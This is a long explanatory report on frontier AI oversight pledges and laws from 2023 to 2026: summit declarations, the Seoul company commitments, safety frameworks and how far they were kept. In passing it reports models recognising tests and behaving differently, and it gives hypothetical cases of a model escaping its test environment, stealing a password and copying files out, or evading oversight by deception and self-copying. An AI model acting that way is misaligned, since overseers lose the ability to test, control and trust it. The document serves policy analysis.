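# International commitments on frontier AI oversight: what was pledged, what was carried out, and how national positions compare

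## What oversight of frontier AI means and how to judge whether a pledge was carried out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those about to exceed them. Oversight of frontier AI means the arrangements that let people outside a development team (regulators, government testers, independent researchers, the public) learn what such models can do, and that let someone hold a model back if it is too dangerous to release. Since 2023 governments and AI companies have made many promises about this oversight, only a few of which now have laws behind them. Here, a commitment or pledge is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce, and a binding measure is a law, regulation, treaty or order that creates a legal duty.

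The timing is easy to explain. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and technology firms then poured billions of dollars into models of their own, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) recounted. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", conceded that nobody fully understood what the models could do, and argued that the risks crossed borders. Few governments had a law ready for any of this. A pledge takes weeks to agree and a statute usually takes years. The companies that made commitments to the White House in July 2023 said they meant to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good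 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### A moving definition and a fixed number

The governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Companies used almost the same words in Seoul six months later, in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also defines the frontier by capability, without setting a numerical threshold. It extends the term to specialised models, and to agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) and robots built on frontier models.

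A relative definition keeps up with the technology, but it is awkward to base a duty on. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so a company could have released a model almost as powerful as the leader's without the commitments applying to it. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang and colleagues note. Under both versions, somebody still has to decide what "more powerful" means.

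Lawmakers in the EU and California instead chose thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Legal duties begin above these thresholds. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full capacity for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, roughly what a thousand such chips would perform in a year, and California's is ten times higher. EU law presumes that a model above its threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which carry the heaviest duties (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in that category.

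Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for setting thresholds by the number of operations used in training, even though the concern is what a model can do. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing anyone's trade secrets. And because compute costs money, the threshold spares small firms. They want it used only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will take a specified step, would then determine what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws the same distinction and calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy"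 for risk, because it stands in for capability, which is itself only a stand-in for risk.

Fixed compute thresholds can miss capable models. Training methods improve, so the same ability needs fewer operations each year. Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures: an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model answering once might take only 10²⁴ in a model allowed to try repeatedly. The second model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that critics mistake a filter for a full set of rules.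 That is a fair answer to the complaint that compute is too crude to decide which safeguards a model needs, but a much weaker one to the complaint that the filter misses dangerous models, because a model that nobody flags gets no closer look.

Both laws provide for revision. The Commission must amend its threshold when needed to reflect the state of the art. In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

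### The five duties

Pledges and laws on frontier AI differ widely in wording, but five duties cover most of what they require of developers.

1. Publishing a safety framework, which is a document saying which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company states on its website that it checks whether each model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and that it will not release such a model until its safeguards reliably block that help.
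2. Testing before release. Three weeks before launch, staff set the model loose on a replica of a bank's network and record how far it gets.
3. Outside evaluation, also called independent evaluation: people who do not work for the developer test the model, with enough access to judge its risks. A government's AI safety or security institute (a public body that tests advanced models) might receive the model a month early, including a version without its safety filters, and write its own report.
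4. Reporting serious incidents. A model breaks out of its test environment and reaches the open internet, and the company tells the regulator within days.
5. Stopping at agreed risk limits. Tests show that a half-trained model has crossed a capability threshold, and the company halts training until it has safeguards that work.

The Seoul text includes some version of every duty except reporting serious incidents to the authorities. That duty appears in California's law and in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement by 22 leaders.

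Some of these duties demand much more of a company than others. A few staff can write a framework and publish it online. Stopping could mean giving up the company's next product, and a company can be held to a limit only if it has written that limit in terms someone can test. A developer that has published a framework has therefore started on one duty, but the document alone doesn't show whether it has carried out the other four.

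### Declarations, commitments, codes, statutes and treaties

The force of a pledge depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two kinds, declarations and a company commitment. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May and ministers agreed a further statement on 22 May. Both are declarations, in which governments state shared aims but take on no legal duty. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also of 21 May, are a company commitment, in which firms promise to behave in a certain way and risk at most their reputation if they break the promise. In September 2026 six US companies signed an accord at the White House, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* classifies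 as self-regulation. "Morally binding" is a fair description of company commitments in general. Governments and companies can also sign the same document, as nine of each did with the text that the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and that the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to as the Paris call.

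A code of practice is harder to classify, because its force depends on whether a statute backs it. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers has no statute behind it, while the EU's code is backed by the AI Act. Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but developers of the largest models must comply with the Act either way. According to the text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, they may rely on an approved code to show that they comply, and those who don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

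A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, normally with penalties. An executive order by a US president can also create duties, but the next president can cancel it. The October 2023 order, which had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, was cancelled in January 2025. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and they must usually pass their own laws before it applies to companies. A treaty can found an organisation without requiring anyone to test a model. According to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

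### Five stages, from promise to penalty

A pledge can reach five stages: announced, carried out voluntarily, written into law, in force, and enforced.

In a hypothetical case, the government of Arland hosts a summit in March, where it and a developer called Tarn announce a pledge that serious AI incidents will no longer be kept secret. In October a Tarn model under test steals a password and copies files to an outside server. No law requires Tarn to tell anyone, but it carries out the pledge voluntarily by sending the ministry a four-page account. The following year Arland's parliament writes the pledge into law, passing an act that requires developers to report such incidents within ten days or be fined. The duty comes into force nine months later, and until then Tarn can still keep quiet without breaking any rule. The next spring a rival firm, Pell, hides an incident, and the regulator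 enforces the duty by investigating and fining Pell after an employee tips it off.

Real cases skip steps or go backwards. Tarn might have stayed silent in October, and parliament might have acted for that reason. A later parliament might repeal the act. It is also easy to misjudge whether a law that is in force is being enforced. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, it took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A year without a penalty under such a law might mean that every developer complied, or that nobody checked whether they did.

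### Why it is hard to tell whether anyone kept a promise

The most careful attempt to score a set of AI pledges shows how hard this is to do reliably. Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used the public record to answer them for all 16 companies that signed, which makes 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The average company scored 53%, so yes and no answers were about evenly split, and two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

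Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For instance, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children". Meta received the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The wording of pledges had not obviously improved three years later. In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A developer that gives outsiders no access to its model can say it judged access inappropriate, and nothing in the wording proves it wrong.

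A pledge without a deadline is also hard to judge. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop proposals for assessing AI risks "over the coming months", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Because they set no date, the pledge could go unfulfilled indefinitely without being broken. The companies at Seoul, however, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and that deadline let outsiders check whether they had kept their promise.

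Some pledges make no one in particular responsible. The Call for Control asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", so no single state is at fault if none is created. It is also a mistake to ask the same thing of every signatory, whether or not it applies to them. Fourteen of the 16 White House signatories got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no audio or image models.

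Most of the evidence is held by the companies themselves. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a score based on public documents cannot distinguish poor security from good security kept private to avoid helping thieves. The Seoul text expressly lets companies withhold details that would raise risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Companies also rewrite their commitments, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, so anyone judging compliance has to check which version was in effect at the time. Verification, meaning methods by which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement, would settle such questions, but there is little of it so far. Even for the simpler task of reporting incidents and near misses, the World Internet Conference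 found relatively stable arrangements in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined.

Even when good evidence shows that a company or government did what it pledged, the pledge may not have caused it. This is the problem of attribution. All 16 signatories reported what their models could do, but a company with something to sell would do that anyway. The seven firms that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signers' business, in which case the gap reflects the kind of firm that signed early more than the effect of signing.

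The timing of a law can sometimes rule out a possible cause. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before Bletchley, so the summits cannot have started it, though they may have influenced the late negotiations over the largest models. California's law is more likely to show the summits' influence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to make years of voluntary corporate commitments enforceable. According to the legislature's own findings, in AGORA's copy, major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but the reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. This is about as direct a link as one can hope for, but it is between company practice and the law. In the findings, the legislature credits an expert report and legislative hearings and does not name any summit.

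### The main pledges and laws by date

| Pledge or law | Date |
|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 |
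| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
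| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 |
| Paris Declaration (Paris Call) | 9 November 2026 |
| Dumfries House Principles | Reported 4 December 2026 |

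## What governments promised at the AI summits from 2023 to 2026

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023: at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended in a text that binds nobody, and most of the wording is too loose to check. (At Bletchley, for instance, governments resolved "to work together in an inclusive manner".) A few promises do name a product, a body or a date. These are the ones that bear on frontier AI:

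| Promise | Summit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | Bletchley | International AI Safety Report, first full edition January 2025 |
| Develop an international network of safety institutes | Seoul | Launched November 2024 |
| Collaborate on guidelines for safety testing | Seoul | First guidance document, 2026 |
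| Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Seoul | None appeared |
| Start a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI | Paris | UN resolution, August 2025 |

New Delhi has no row because its declaration contains no such promise.

### Bletchley and the scientific report

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries put most of the burden on companies. They wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should meet it through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each to develop its own "risk-based policies", while noting that "our approaches may differ". That caveat makes it hard to see what a government could do, or fail to do, that would break the second promise.

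The Declaration matters mainly because it is still the only summit text on frontier risk that both the United States and China have endorsed. Even at Bletchley, a smaller group without China did the more practical work. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, backed a separate statement on cooperation between governments and developers on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023).

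The scientific promise led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates came out later that year, *First key update* (2025) on capabilities in October and *Second key update* (2025) on safeguards in November. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China nominated someone to the panel, but the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

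By the standards of summit promises this is a clear success, but the report can only inform oversight. It makes no policy recommendations and carries no power to compel companies to disclose information. It found that policymakers still have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their models. It also found that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. So more than two years after governments promised a shared evidence base, there was little evidence on whether the companies' own checks work.

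### Seoul and the missing thresholds

Seoul produced the most specific language on oversight of any summit in the series. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Declaration, the same group that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. The longer Ministerial Statement was backed by 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed as backing the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. Chinese officials attended and took part in the discussions, according to the British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which gives no reason for China's absence from the list.

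In the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian Department of Industry published, governments recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe unless someone reduces them, and had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France.

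The ministers' timetable was more definite than the press release's "over the coming months", though an "ambition" is less binding than a deadline. The press release also announced "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not said that the thresholds would be shared. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and that countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe".

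The companies did their half of this, at least on paper, but the governments published no joint proposal on thresholds before Paris, and none of the later summit texts covers the subject.

The consequences are visible in the safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared. Meta promises not to release models it rates "high" risk. OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for models it rates "high", and Microsoft requires further review and mitigations. Nvidia scores its models from one to five, while xAI relies on public benchmark scores. The ratings don't measure the same thing, so a regulator can't use them to compare how cautious the companies are. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are normal in aviation and nuclear power.

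Staffing is probably part of the reason this promise failed when others in the same documents succeeded. The scientific report had a chair, a writing team of more than 30 people and a secretariat shared between the UK's institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. For thresholds, ministers listed the groups they would collaborate with but put nobody in charge. The politics were also harder, because a government that agrees a certain ability is too dangerous then has to decide what to do about a company whose model has it, while publishing a review of the science requires no such decision. Donald Trump, who had little interest in his predecessor's AI safety agenda, also took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

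### The institutes and their network

The leaders at Seoul supported efforts "to create or expand" AI safety institutes, wording that covered those that already existed. The UK and the US had announced theirs around the time of Bletchley, and Japan launched one in February 2024. South Korea and Canada opened institutes in November 2024, and Australia did not announce one until November 2025. The summit led directly to the network that joins these institutes, though not to the creation of all of them.

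That network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after leaders said they wanted one. Its founding document, the Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), explicitly builds on the Seoul text. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Declaration but have no seat of their own. China is not a member either, so the main forum for government testers does not include the country whose developers come closest to matching American ones.

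The members planned to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They were cautious about testing, writing that their work "may include conducting joint testing exercises". They did carry some out. In the first, testers from the US, the UK and Singapore evaluated Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could already download. Later exercises in 2025 covered other languages and AI agents. The testers wanted to learn why two competent teams can get different results from the same model. This work helps lay the groundwork for outside evaluation, but it doesn't check models that companies are about to release.

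In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of the technology, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The British and American institutes had dropped "Safety" from their own names earlier that year.

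The name change alone proves little, but the network's output has since become more concrete. Members met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, as they completed their first guidance document, which is intended for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep results comparable, log and debug tests, and elicit a model's best performance. The last of these matters a good deal. If one team gives a model a single attempt to break into a server, and another gives the same model better tools and fifty attempts, the first may report that it is harmless and the second that it is dangerous, even though both recorded their results honestly.

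Canada's institute also published an argument for being open about the purpose and methods of evaluations but withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to start by asking what decision their results would inform. All of this improves outside evaluations where they take place, but it doesn't give evaluators access to models, because the network has no power to make a company hand one over.

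### Paris: a different subject

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists priorities such as wider access, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. The signatories also announced a platform to support AI in the public interest. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention frontier AI, thresholds or outside evaluation.

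The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that circulated in Brussels three days before the summit, already lacked these subjects and differs only slightly from the final version, so nobody removed them in the final bargaining. The governments that had set the deadline for proposals on thresholds therefore said nothing when it passed.

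Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The American position is clearest from Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit, which warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The British, by contrast, thought the statement too weak on governance. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on how global governance would work and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

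Defenders of the new agenda had a reasonable case. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government with no frontier developer and few users has little reason to send its leader to a summit about thresholds. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, argued in a foreword to the 2026 safety report that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. A safety regime would also struggle to win global support if most countries had no part in writing it.

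That is a good argument for adding inclusion to the agenda, but it doesn't explain why frontier safety had to be removed. The ministers at Seoul had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in a single statement of only a few pages.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as having moved from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration is consistent with this, as the full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "frontier" or "safety" and uses "voluntary" ten times. The passage closest to oversight recognises the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. The declaration also welcomes a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can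 use. In his foreword that same month, Vaishnaw had spoken well of testing models and of thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but his government's declaration included neither.

The New Delhi summit's additions on frontier models were two voluntary commitments by developers, reported in Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Developers would share anonymised data on how people use AI and evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Better testing in Hindi or Swahili would close a gap, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, but neither commitment limits what a company may release.

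The declaration drew the widest support of the series. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries when India released it, and the Indian government's list later reached 90, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed it. Brookings considers the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, but the text asks so little that Washington had nothing to resist. The UK's endorsement is harder to square with its earlier position, since it had turned down the Paris statement partly for neglecting national security, and the declaration it endorsed a year later asks governments for even less on the risks of the most capable models.

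Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The governments in New Delhi set no frontier AI task for it to complete, so it will not inherit overdue work of the kind that governments ignored in Paris.

### South Korea: a host that passed a law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it concerns ordinary uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues mention it for its requirements on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. It also has a provision for the largest models, and an accompanying decree applies this to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses.

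Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also run a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. These requirements cover much of testing and part of incident reporting, two of the five oversight duties. The Act does not require developers to publish a safety framework, admit outside evaluators or stop at a set limit.

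The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, which a frontier developer can spend on computing in minutes. A company that neglects its risk assessment can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministry order to fix the problem. Although the Act is in force, the ministry has said that it will impose no fines for at least the first year.

South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the country hosted the Seoul summit and made pledges there. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an early combined version in February 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The resulting Act's most visible link with the Seoul summit is that it gives a legal basis to the national AI safety institute, which the government opened six months after leaders at the summit called for such bodies.

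## The company commitments made in Seoul and how far they were kept

Governments at Seoul put off setting thresholds for severe risk, but sixteen companies promised to set their own when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China, as MLex (2025) reported.

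### What the companies promised

The signatories agreed to three outcomes and eight numbered undertakings, which AGORA reproduces in full. In outline:

| Outcome | Undertakings |
|---|---|
| Companies manage the risks of their models | I. Assess risks across a model's life, including before release. II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds. IV. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. V. Keep improving their ability to do all this. |
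| Companies are accountable | VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources. |
| Companies are transparent | VII. Publish how they carry out I to VI, except where that would raise risk or expose sensitive commercial information disproportionately. VIII. Explain how outsiders take part, if they do. |

Undertaking IV is the strongest. Companies said they would continue with a model only if they judged the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government put this promise near the top of its announcement and noted that companies from China and the UAE had also made it.

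Each company, though, chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not say who should be able to do so. Undertaking VIII is weaker still, since a company that gives outsiders no access to its models can satisfy it by saying so.

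Companies promised to publish a safety framework covering all this by the summit in France. They reserved the right to change their approach later if they explained the changes publicly. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That list matches the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item for item, so evidence about how well companies kept those commitments is also relevant to the Seoul ones.

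### How many companies published a framework?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. METR, a research organisation that proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, keeps an index of them called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It lists frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists none for six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR puts the other two in a separate list: IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

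The compliance rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what one counts:

| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any relevant document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| A safety framework for severe risks | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| A safety framework, original signatories only | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| A safety framework, original signatories only, leaving out xAI's draft | 9 of 16 | 56% |
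| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and release | 6 of 20 | 30% |

The 70% figure is too high, because companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and a summary of existing practice isn't one. The original sixteen signatories are a fairer group for judging the deadline, since the other four signed only days before it. The 63% figure for that group is still slightly high, because xAI had published only a draft when METR reviewed the frameworks in March 2025, and its later version dates from August. So at most nine of the sixteen had a finished framework on time.

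The pledge could have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had theirs by the time of the summit.

The total does not appear to have changed since. METR still counted twelve in December 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same number in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework. The institute did not examine the other four companies that METR listed as having none, so one of them may have published a framework since, but twelve of twenty is the best available figure for late 2026, nearly two years after the deadline. The difficulty of the task probably does not explain the delay, since Naver and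 Cohere, which are far smaller than Google, have published frameworks.

The commitments' geographical reach has also been narrower in practice than the British government advertised. In the UAE, G42 published a framework but the Technology Innovation Institute did not. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

### Thresholds, halting and outside evaluation

A company can publish a framework that leaves out most of what it promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks clause by clause. Nine set capability thresholds, nine name conditions for halting a release, and eight name conditions for halting development. Only six do all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six companies are the basis for the 30% in the table.

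METR recorded whether a clause was present, but some clauses are much firmer than others. Microsoft wrote that if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, it would pause development and deployment until its safeguards were adequate. Nvidia got credit for mentioning "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which does not specify when a pause would be necessary. Google DeepMind got credit for describing when it would consider a risk acceptable, which only implies that it would otherwise stop.

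The thresholds vary just as much. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. That describes the danger well, but two competent testers could disagree about whether a model had reached it. xAI set numerical limits. It would release a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model and the tests could check both figures, but a model that lied 49% of the time would meet the honesty limit. The Seoul signatories wanted thresholds that people could assess, and xAI's example shows that a threshold can meet that standard without offering much protection.

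METR's tallies are less useful on outside evaluation because METR counts it under "accountability", which all twelve frameworks cover but which a company can satisfy with purely internal arrangements such as a review board. The clauses on outside evaluation leave companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI says that if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". In the version METR examined, Anthropic promised to seek input from outside experts and to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures. That reviewer would not judge whether the results were safe. G42 promised a yearly external review of its framework, which would also check the document more than a model.

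Companies have done less than even these clauses call for. Expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that almost no company had its safety evaluations reviewed in a genuinely independent way. They noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely inside the company. An evaluation at that stage can still inform the public release, but it comes too late to guard against dangers from internal use.

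Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's institute test their models before release. In late April 2024, before the Seoul commitments were signed, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given these problems, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first. The companies at Seoul promised less on outside testing than the four had earlier, agreeing only that their risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

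*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the most demanding assessment of the documents, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic's the highest. They suggest that even the best framework left out most of what the risk management specialists who did the scoring would expect to find. But the criteria set an ideal standard that no company promised to meet at Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

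### Looser promises, and one pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the six companies with the fullest set of clauses, have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came too close to a limit, according to the AI Safety Index. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

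OpenAI moved first, revising its framework in April 2025 so that it might release a risky model if a competitor had already released a similar one, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Anthropic made the most discussed change. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger protections against states stealing a model are now among the recommendations for the industry.

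Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could say more, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were already available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
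- Some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

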